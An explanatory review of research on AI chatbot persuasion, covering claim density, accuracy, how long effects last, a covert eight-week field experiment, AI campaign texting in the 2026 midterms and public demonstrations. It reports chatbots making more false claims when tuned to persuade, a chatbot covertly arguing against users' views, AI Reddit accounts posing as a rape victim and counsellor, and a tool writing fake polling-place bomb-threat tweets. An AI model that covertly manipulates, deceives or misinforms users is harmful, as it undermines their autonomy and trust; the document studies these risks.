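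Other results on personalisation are mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes four studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed non-personalised ones. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, however, texts that GPT-4 wrote to fit each reader's age, politics and most important personal value changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a generic appeal might work better when the data about people is unreliable.

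Giving a chatbot personal information about participants beforehand may add little, because they reveal so much during the conversation and the chatbot can respond to what they say. Personalisation could still matter more outside these experiments, for example by helping a campaign decide whom to contact. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly tested personalisation, so there is especially little evidence about its effect in comparisons of AI with humans.

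### Claim density

The prompt that told the models to use facts was the most persuasive, and it also led them to make the most factual claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. It includes statements such as "Rents rose by 8% last year" but not opinions such as "rents are unfair." In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

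The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. Across all the conditions in the experiments, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

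Claim density only partly explains why these models were persuasive. The reward model increased the open models' claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about a third of a point, but the reward model added 2.3 points. The reward model must also have been selecting replies for some other quality.

Newer models may make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model given the same persuasion prompt, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, but the comparison was not controlled.

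### Slowing the AI down

In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI would still win if it could say no more than a person could. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words, both based on the elite debaters' messages. The models did not follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers set a new target each day:

Next target = (51 − *p* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

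Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *m* is the models' average message length so far. If the models had averaged 57 words over the first half of the study, the target for the rest would have been 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with either version of the AI lasted about six and a half turns, so the number of turns cannot explain the drop in persuasiveness.

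The researchers then compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Differences in claim density could account for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (*R*² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same increase in persuasion as going from 20 to 40. It was about equally strong among the human groups and among the AI groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

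This is strong evidence that the amount of information matters, because participants were randomly assigned to the slowed AI or the ordinary one. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes it less likely that length alone explains why long messages are persuasive.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the claims themselves caused the persuasion. The restriction changed the delay, the length and the number of claims together, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, as the claim-density explanation predicts. But they also rated it 6 or 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt. The *R*² of 0.89 comes from only 13 averages, and anything else that rises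 with the number of claims would produce a similar figure.

The debaters' results also suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used each one more effectively.

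### Other explanations

Several processes could link more claims to more persuasion:

- Each claim may change the listener's mind a little.
- A persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to hit on one that matters to the listener.
- The number of arguments may make a case look strong even if the listener doesn't examine them.
- Long, fast replies may leave listeners less time to think of objections.
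- Models that make more claims may also choose better arguments or explain them more clearly.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot separate the first three. The differences matter because a listener learns something by weighing each claim, but not by simply being impressed by how many there are.

The chatbot's manner could also affect how persuasive it is. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes conversations in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also used longer words, agreed with participants more often and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. People found it more pleasant to talk to. Any of these habits could have made it more persuasive, but they occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which did.

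*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated some of the possible causes by removing them one at a time. The researchers asked 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4. The standard conversation, in which the chatbot argued against the theory with reasons and evidence, reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change detectably weakened the effect, including presenting the conversation as a debate and telling participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Even a chatbot told only to inform people reduced belief by 11.6 points.

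One group talked to a chatbot told to be brief. It wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. At the 0.3 points per claim from the 2025 experiments, 8.5 fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, too little for this experiment to detect. The results support the view that chatbots persuade mostly through evidence and argument, at least for conspiracy beliefs, but they don't settle how much the number of claims matters.

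In a second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message written for the participant had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation, so the chatbot probably didn't succeed mainly by building rapport or wearing people down over several turns. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI more, but Costello and colleagues found a large effect even among those with low trust.

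All of this evidence concerns beliefs and attitudes. In the petition experiments, information about the issue produced the fewest signatures, so claim density may be a poor guide to what makes people act.

### The cost in accuracy

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, it matters whether the claims are true. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample that both rated. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' fairly lenient threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

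The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.
- The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.
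- Imitation training increased accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore have read nearly seven inaccurate claims in a conversation with one of the most persuasive chatbots, compared with about one in an average conversation.

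The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A second analysis found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more false ones were not more persuasive. If that is right, lying does not itself help a persuader, but skipping fact-checking may help by allowing more claims.

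Participants were poor at judging how accurate their partner was. In the contest with expert humans, they rated how far they thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. Participants could not easily have checked a stream of claims during a chat, and many concerned details that few people would know.

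People may still resist some falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared AI persuaders that argued for true positions with others that argued for false ones. On participants' first trials, the AI succeeded 82% of the time with the truth and 60% with a falsehood. On their final trials, the rates were 81% and 78%, and the difference was no longer significant. A false conclusion may be easier to reject than a false detail that supports an opinion about policy, which would help explain why this result looks more encouraging than the correlation of 0.05.

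### Why people argue back less

Chatbots may also be persuasive because people resist a machine less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published under the same title in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the opinion each participant first gave.

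People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to persuade it, so they spent less effort defending their own position and became more open to the AI's.

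The same model wrote every reply, so better arguments or a faster pace cannot explain the difference. Counterarguing is a less certain explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued. People may argue less because they find a case convincing. Few people care much about when to exercise, so the result may not extend to topics like immigration or abortion.

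Reduced counterarguing probably explains little of AI's lead over expert humans, because the researchers in that contest did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. It could make chatbots more persuasive in ordinary use, where people usually know they are talking to a machine. The evidence is divided, however, because a chatbot also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human expert. People may have one reason to stop arguing with a machine and another to defer to an expert, and neither reason applies to a stranger in an online study.

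## How much of the effect remains outside the experiment

Most persuasion experiments measure the opinions of paid volunteers within minutes of a conversation. A political campaign needs people to answer its messages, and then needs their opinions to stay changed until they vote. Follow-up surveys, a long field experiment and the American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how much of the effect is lost under those conditions.

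### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The conversations had moved opinion by slightly more than 10 points, so about 4 points were left.

The American election trial had a similar result. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one-third of the effect remained after a month (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). If Trump voters' views faded at that rate, their 3.9-point shift towards Harris would have shrunk to about 1.3 points. Rand put retention in Britain at around half, which is higher than the published figures. He also said that social scientists seldom find any effect that lasts a month.

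Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. The 2024 chatbot experiment reduced such beliefs by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought. One possible reason is that people remember what is wrong with a specific claim, but keep hearing arguments from both sides about immigration. But the studies also used different participants, models and questions, any of which could explain the difference.

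The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. For half of them, at least ten months had passed. The table gives the effects in points on the 0–100 agreement scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5–10 months later | Retention |
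|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, down from 5.6 points immediately after the conversations. The 14% retention figure is rough, since the interval in the table corresponds to retention of anywhere from 3% to 26%.

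Opinions seem to move back towards where they started, quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but much more of the AI's effect remained than that. This comparison combines two studies with different models, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. Its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to examine each claim, and psychologists have found that opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, but this is only weak evidence against the concern because the estimate of human retention is so imprecise.

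About four and a half months after the fundraising study, participants made a new decision about giving, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. In the November version of the paper, the AI's immediate lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence per person (10.8 in the June version). At the follow-up, the lead was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

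Fading matters less for charities and petitions, because donations and signatures given on the day still count. It matters most when the decision comes later, as when a campaign talks to voters in June about a November election. A campaign could hold its conversations in the final days instead, but none of these follow-ups measured how much of the effect disappears in the first week or two.

A chatbot could also talk to the same people repeatedly. The AI's advantage was much smaller months later, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Many people already use a chatbot every day, so a persuader who controlled that chatbot would have many chances to influence them.

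### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. It randomly assigned them to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
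- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. If the standard deviation were 28 points on a 0–100 scale, these effects would be about 1 point and 10 points. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

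The 21 points in the group that had the open conversation are close to the 20.3 that Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiment on tuition fees. The covert chatbot's small effect was therefore not due to unusually stubborn participants or a policy that was unusually hard to argue about.

The covert effect may have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size and first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would extend about 0.05 standard deviations either side of the estimate, from slightly below zero to about 0.085. The top of that range is less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

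#### Why the covert chatbot did so little

Secrecy probably didn't make the covert chatbot less persuasive, and it may have helped. Costello and colleagues found, in work on conspiracy beliefs, that telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in July 2026, in which disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive.

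A more likely explanation is that the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. In an open conversation, a participant spends several minutes on one policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention the subject, and people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy.

How often the policy came up also affects how to interpret the average. If only one participant in ten raised it, an average of 0.034 would mean an effect of about 0.34 among those who did, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. If almost everyone raised it often, the covert arguments were weak even when people read them. Covert persuasion would be a much greater concern in the first case, because it could work well on subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day.

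Timing may explain a little of the gap. Researchers usually measure the effect of an open conversation immediately, whereas some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old by the end of the study. But even after fading for a month at the rate found in Britain, the open conversation's effect would still have been 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

#### Whether surveys overstate the risk

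Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good argument against the common mistake of applying the experiments' estimates to every chatbot user. The experiments estimate the effect of having a persuasive conversation, so applying their results to all users greatly overstates chatbots' influence. Eight weeks of deliberate argument also gave little sign that small influences compound with regular use, at least on this policy.

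The result may not extend to other subjects. People ask chatbots for advice about their health, money and relationships, so a chatbot that was secretly trying to persuade them would have more chances to argue about a food supplement than about a tax. People may also have weaker opinions about supplements than about taxes.

Some evidence suggests that weeks of use can change preferences outside politics. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some participants and non-personal topics to others, and let the rest choose their own. They also asked whether participants would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a person. The conversations shifted this preference even among people who had not chosen AI support. Nobody had told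 ChatGPT to cause this shift, so the trial is evidence of the influence of regular use, not of deliberate persuasion.

Longer use could increase the covert effect, but not necessarily by much. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total after a year would be about 0.22. If instead each month added a fixed amount and only 39% of the total carried over to the next month, the effect would level off at about 0.04. The second assumption fits the one-month follow-ups better, although it leaves out the small part of an opinion change that seems to last.

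Kalla's conclusion is hardest to apply to people who use chatbots without being made to. Some people like to argue with a chatbot about politics or ask it how to vote, and for them a survey experiment may be a fair model of what happens. However, people who choose to talk to a candidate's chatbot may mostly be that candidate's supporters, whose opinions moved least in the election trials. The chatbot could still get them to act, since signing rose in the petition experiments mainly among people who already supported the cause.

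Some unwilling audiences are also easier to reach than Kalla's argument implies. Linch describes a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers posted replies written by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The AI accounts appear to have changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, where contractors only rated similar arguments, GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th percentile.

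In the Zurich experiment, which the researchers abandoned after a public backlash, their accounts hid that an AI was writing, and some claimed false identities, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. But the people who read the replies had asked for arguments, so the experiment suggests that AI can persuade unpaid people who are already looking for a debate, but doesn't show that it can persuade people who aren't.

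### What reaching voters costs

A campaign cannot secretly change ChatGPT, so it has to find an audience for a chatbot of its own. In the Bloomberg column *AI chatbots are becoming dangerously effective at political persuasion*, Olson (2025) estimates that a moderately resourced campaign could set one up in a few weeks, with computing costs of around $50,000. The campaign could put the chatbot on a website or use it to message voters. Olson expects that getting people into a long conversation would be harder than setting up the chatbot.

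The estimate Simon cites, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot against $100 by traditional methods, takes this into account. A chatbot can write an argument for almost nothing, but reaching the voter still costs money, so the campaign saves only a quarter to a half of the total. At those prices, a campaign with $1 million would persuade about 13,300 to 20,800 people with a chatbot, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods, which is a useful advantage but not enough to transform most elections.

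The cost per person also depends heavily on how long they need to stay persuaded. If the estimate counts people immediately after the conversation and 36% of the effect remains a month later, the cost of each change that lasts a month rises to between $133 and $208. Traditional persuasion fades too, so its cost would also rise, and the chatbot could still be cheaper.

#### Campaign texts in 2026

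American campaigns tried AI text messaging during the 2026 midterms. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, said his firm had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 texts. The rate was slightly higher for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the U.S. House in West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot, or about 17 for every 1,000 texts.

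The campaign or its supplier gives the chatbot approved material, such as speeches and press releases. The chatbot sends the first text, and the voter can reply, ignore it or opt out. One supplier, Convos.ai, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100 during the conversation, so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Vector uses a second AI system to check replies before they go out. This may improve accuracy, but it also makes the chatbot somewhat slower, and speed seems to have helped AI beat expert humans.

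Vector also trained its chatbot in deep canvassing. In the 2025 experiments, that method did worse than a simple instruction to persuade, but the participants had already agreed to talk. Its emphasis on listening could help more when voters can stop replying at any moment. Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though that hour may include long gaps when they aren't paying attention.

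A campaign could find these conversations worthwhile even if the chatbot changed very few minds. Parsi's campaign received a transcript, a summary and a score for each one, and planned to have volunteers follow up by phone. Parsi himself called voters whom the chatbot had rated as strongly opposed to him. The campaign says it tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot, but most states don't require this.

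### From a million texts to lasting changes

The calculation below roughly estimates how many people a campaign could persuade by text, using Vector's response rate, the 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation and the 14% retention from the contest with expert humans.

| Stage | Assumption | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | One per person | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations | 35,000 for every 3 million texts | About 11,700 |
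| Changed answers on a policy | 21 in every 100 conversations | About 2,450 |
| Changes left after 5–10 months | 14% | About 340 |

By this estimate, the campaign would change one answer for about every 400 texts, and one in seven of those changes would last. Almost 99% of the people it contacted would never have a conversation with the chatbot. Doubling the response rate would help the campaign as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and the response rate has more room to improve.

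The calculation is a rough guide, because it combines studies that measured different things in different people. The 14% comes from ratings of British policies, and nobody knows whether yes-or-no answers about an American policy fade at the same rate. The uncertainty in the 14% alone would put the final number between about 75 and 630. If the vote took place a month after the conversations, between 880 and 1,030 changes would remain instead of 340, based on the British one-month results.

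The number of conversations is also uncertain. Some people probably send a line or two and stop, whereas participants in an experiment stay for several minutes. If only the 10% to 20% who stayed for an hour received the full effect, and the others were unmoved, the campaign would immediately change about 250 to 490 answers. Those who reply might also be existing supporters, or people who enjoy arguing and don't intend to change their minds.

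A campaign usually wants votes for a candidate, which are harder to change than opinions on a policy. At the American election trial's rate of one in 25, a campaign that held 11,700 conversations would change about 470 voting intentions. If a third of those changes lasted a month, about 155 would remain. Even this estimate assumes that voters who reply to a text respond like people in a paid study.

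The result would be very different for a company that controlled a popular chatbot, because it would already have an audience. If it covertly argued for a policy to 10 million users and had the field experiment's 1-point effect, it would change 100,000 answers. A campaign would have to send about 41 million texts to change as many. The field experiment is therefore less reassuring about companies than about campaigns, although the true effect may be zero and a company that did this would risk being caught.

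### The missing evidence from real elections

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part of changing minds and that getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if anyone can now use a technology that persuades better than experts, its effects should be visible in the world. Tadepalli finds almost none.

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

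The poll results are strong evidence against an overwhelming effect but only weak evidence against a modest one. Ordinary advertisements probably shift votes by less than a point, so a four-point polling error could have hidden the effect of AI-generated ones that worked equally well. These advertisements were also a different kind of persuasion from a conversation. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that researchers and campaign strategists found many of them altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. One showed James Talarico defacing a Bible. He won his race in Texas, but that doesn't show whether the advertisement lost him votes.

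Text conversations are closer to what the experiments tested, and Tadepalli argues that these failed too. He cites Parsi's 1.7% response rate and the 10% to 20% who stayed for an hour as results from one campaign, but the second figure came from Vector. Both figures measure attention, not persuasion. A low response rate limits how many people a chatbot can persuade, but it doesn't show that those who replied kept their opinions.

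Election results could not have revealed this effect. If all of Vector's 35,000 conversations had been as persuasive as the open one in the field experiment, they would have changed about 7,350 answers, spread across the campaigns the firm worked for. No poll could detect so few. The lack of a swing therefore shows that AI conversations did not reach enough voters to matter nationally, but it is very weak evidence of how persuasive they were.

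Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Models have improved since that report came out in 2024, but operations still seem to struggle to find an audience. CNA cites an analysis by the firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts active before the 2026 midterms drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

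Known operations may give a misleading picture, because investigators are more likely to miss the careful ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, notes that some attempts may be discovered much later and that targets have reasons to keep quiet. This caution is fair, but it is not evidence that successful operations exist.

Linch also finds that the experiments conflict with evidence from the wider world, and he gives the wider world more weight. He places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion. His definition of persuasion includes attracting attention and building relationships, which the experiments don't test. By that definition, a chatbot that nobody answers is a poor persuader, even if it would win any argument people agreed to have with it. Tadepalli similarly calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants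 have already agreed to listen. Neither argument contradicts the experimental results, which describe what happens after a conversation begins.

Campaigns could measure the effect outside the experiment by sending AI texts to a randomly chosen group of voters, then surveying both that group and the voters they didn't text, without mentioning the texts. The difference between the two groups' answers would reflect the effect on everyone who was texted, including those who ignored the message. At 2026 response rates, even a very persuasive chatbot would produce a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point, so the survey would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect it.

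## What interactive demonstrations are and the arguments for them

Interactive demonstrations are one attempt to explain AI safety research to the public. Few lawmakers or election officials have time to read a persuasion trial, and some people in AI safety think publishing more papers won't solve this. Jeffrey Ladish left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control. After a couple of years, he decided that there was plenty of research on the subject but that the field needed communicators to translate it for the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

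### CivAI's briefings, tools and game

Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara started the nonprofit CivAI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT convinced them that AI would soon have serious consequences. CivAI makes live software demonstrations "instead of research papers and abstract discussion". By August 2025, it had given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society groups.

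Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a briefing for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025. CivAI showed them fraudulent emails, fake news articles and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) that it had made with publicly available AI tools and personal details from sources such as LinkedIn. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California State Assembly, let CivAI clone his voice and image for the briefing. Other audiences have included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, police from the Washington area and AARP, which represents older Americans. CivAI also lent its material to Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who presented it to election officials in all 15 counties.

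The public can use many of CivAI's tools online. The one closest to political persuasion is *Voter Turnout Manipulation Using AI*. The user picks a target city and a false story, such as a claim that polling places are dangerous or that the result has already been decided, and the AI writes a tweet to match. For Philadelphia, it wrote a tweet reporting unconfirmed bomb threats at polling locations. CivAI estimates that a person might need ten minutes to research and write such a tweet, while AI does it in a fraction of a second for less than a cent. The tool shows how easily AI can tailor a lie to a city, but not whether anyone would believe the tweet and stay home.

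In August 2025, CivAI (2025) released a voice game in which the player tries to persuade the AI. In *The Orion Project*, one of the game's three storylines, the player must first convince a gatekeeper that they are human. In the next episode, the player tries to persuade Patrick, a researcher, to tell his boss that an AI system has suddenly become much more intelligent. The characters argue back, and they can laugh, cry and yell, which CivAI warns may be unsettling.

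*We Need to Talk*, CivAI's article about why it made the game, lists persuasion among the abilities CivAI wants players to notice. It suggests that players may be convinced by some of the AI's points. That may well happen, but the game doesn't measure it, because players win by changing the character's mind.

### Four forms of demonstration

Researchers have also put persuasive chatbots online. The best known is DebunkBot, a public version of the chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand used to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Users do something different with DebunkBot than with CivAI's projects, so they can learn different things about persuasion from it.

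| Form | Example | What the audience can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a presenter | CivAI's briefing in Sacramento | What AI produced in cases the presenter chose |
| Operating a tool | CivAI's election tweets | What AI produces from the user's own choices |
| Being persuaded | DebunkBot | How it feels to argue with AI, and whether one's own rating changes |
| Persuading the machine | CivAI's voice game | How AI responds to the user's arguments |

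Watching a presenter takes the least effort, and a whole committee can do it at once, but the audience sees only the examples the presenter selected. The presenter can be an AI agent. In CivAI's *AI agents can present our AI demos*, an agent operates the election tool in a web browser and explains it in a synthetic voice.

Operating a tool gives the audience some control over the examples. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) describes a February 2025 event where research groups from 14 universities gave hands-on demonstrations in a congressional office building. Congressional staff and Representative Bill Foster tried tools that designed viruses and faked people's voices. In April 2026, a House committee let members question AI models with and without their safety restrictions, according to AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework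 2026* (2026). Neither event seems to have included a chatbot that tried to change participants' opinions.

A demonstration in which users try to persuade a chatbot character does not show that the chatbot is persuasive, though it is easy to mistake for evidence of this. The character may answer every objection, which shows that the model can argue fluently. If it refuses to give in, it may only be following an instruction to be stubborn, and stubborn arguers can be quite bad at changing other people's minds.

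### Public tools that try to change the user's mind

Costello explains in American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories* that DebunkBot's creators made the website so that people could try the chatbot themselves. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) describes each step of a visit. The visitor writes down a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains why. The AI summarises the theory in a short statement, and the visitor rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100%. The model receives the rating, the explanation and an instruction to talk the visitor out of the belief. It writes the first message, and the visitor can reply three times before rating the statement again.

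In DW's *AI can debunk conspiracy theories. Can it help your uncle?* (2024), the journalist Matthew Ward Agius describes trying the site while pretending to believe that NASA faked the Moon landings, with his belief set at 70. The chatbot pointed out that the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose a hoax, had accepted the landings. When he cited a well-known book that called them a swindle, it replied that the book's author had written brochures for a NASA contractor and had left six years before Apollo 11. He received more than 1,200 words in reply to three prompts and found them compelling. His account shows the detail and pace of the argument better than an average does, but he had no real belief for the chatbot to change.

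The same research team has put similar chatbots online for people with doubts about climate change or the HPV vaccine. Other developers have built tools that come close to demonstrating persuasion:

- ContradictMe presents the strongest case against the user's position, with the aim of helping them make better decisions rather than winning them over.
- *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments* introduces a site where models argue opposite sides of a question. Its developer hopes to rank models by how often they change users' minds.
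- *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a chatbot that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. It asks users afterwards how far it changed their minds.

The last of these shows why users need to rate their views before the conversation. One of the people behind the chatbot acknowledged that some users answer 0 out of 10 because they already agreed. Without a first rating, nobody can tell them apart from users who rejected the whole argument.

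None of these tools appears to show users how far their rating moved. DebunkBot collects both ratings, and its home page promises personalised feedback, but Dollman's description includes no screen that compares the two. Users who remember their first rating can work out the change. CivAI's catalogue doesn't seem to include a tool that shows the change either. One of its tools compares users' answers to political and ethical questions with those of 20 AI models, but it doesn't then try to change the users' answers. Anyone can improvise a demonstration with an ordinary chatbot, as the journalist Caddy (2026) did in *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe*.

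### How a demonstration of being persuaded would run

A complete demonstration would follow the steps of a persuasion trial, with one visitor instead of two groups, and would begin with consent. DebunkBot, for example, is only for adults and asks whether researchers may analyse the conversation. People who refuse can still use it, according to Tech & Learning's *DebunkBot*.

The visitor would then choose a policy, perhaps a higher state pension age, and rate their agreement on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider should have no starting position. DebunkBot's started at 50, and Dollman points out that anyone who clicked through without moving it would have looked undecided both times. The software would save the first rating and hide it, so that the visitor wouldn't feel obliged to repeat it or tempted to change it.

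Next, the software would choose at random whether the chatbot argued for or against the policy, and give it the visitor's rating and reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) also gave its chatbot each participant's rating and reasons. Its conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, short enough for an exhibition stand or a break in a committee meeting. Immediately after the chat, the visitor would rate the same statement again, before seeing any result or explanation that could influence the answer.

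The software would then show both ratings, preferably next to the average changes in a published trial for people who had a persuasive conversation and people who didn't. A visitor whose rating rose from 30 to 42 could see that a 12-point rise was fairly typical of people who talked to a persuasive chatbot, and one whose rating didn't change could see that the average change for that group was still well above zero.

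The hardest decision is when to disclose that the chatbot is trying to persuade. In the British experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who learned this beforehand moved 6.8 points less than people who learned only that the chatbot was an AI (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policies. A demonstration that began with a full explanation could therefore lose much of the effect it was supposed to show. Disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI didn't reduce persuasion in this way, so there is no good reason to leave that out.

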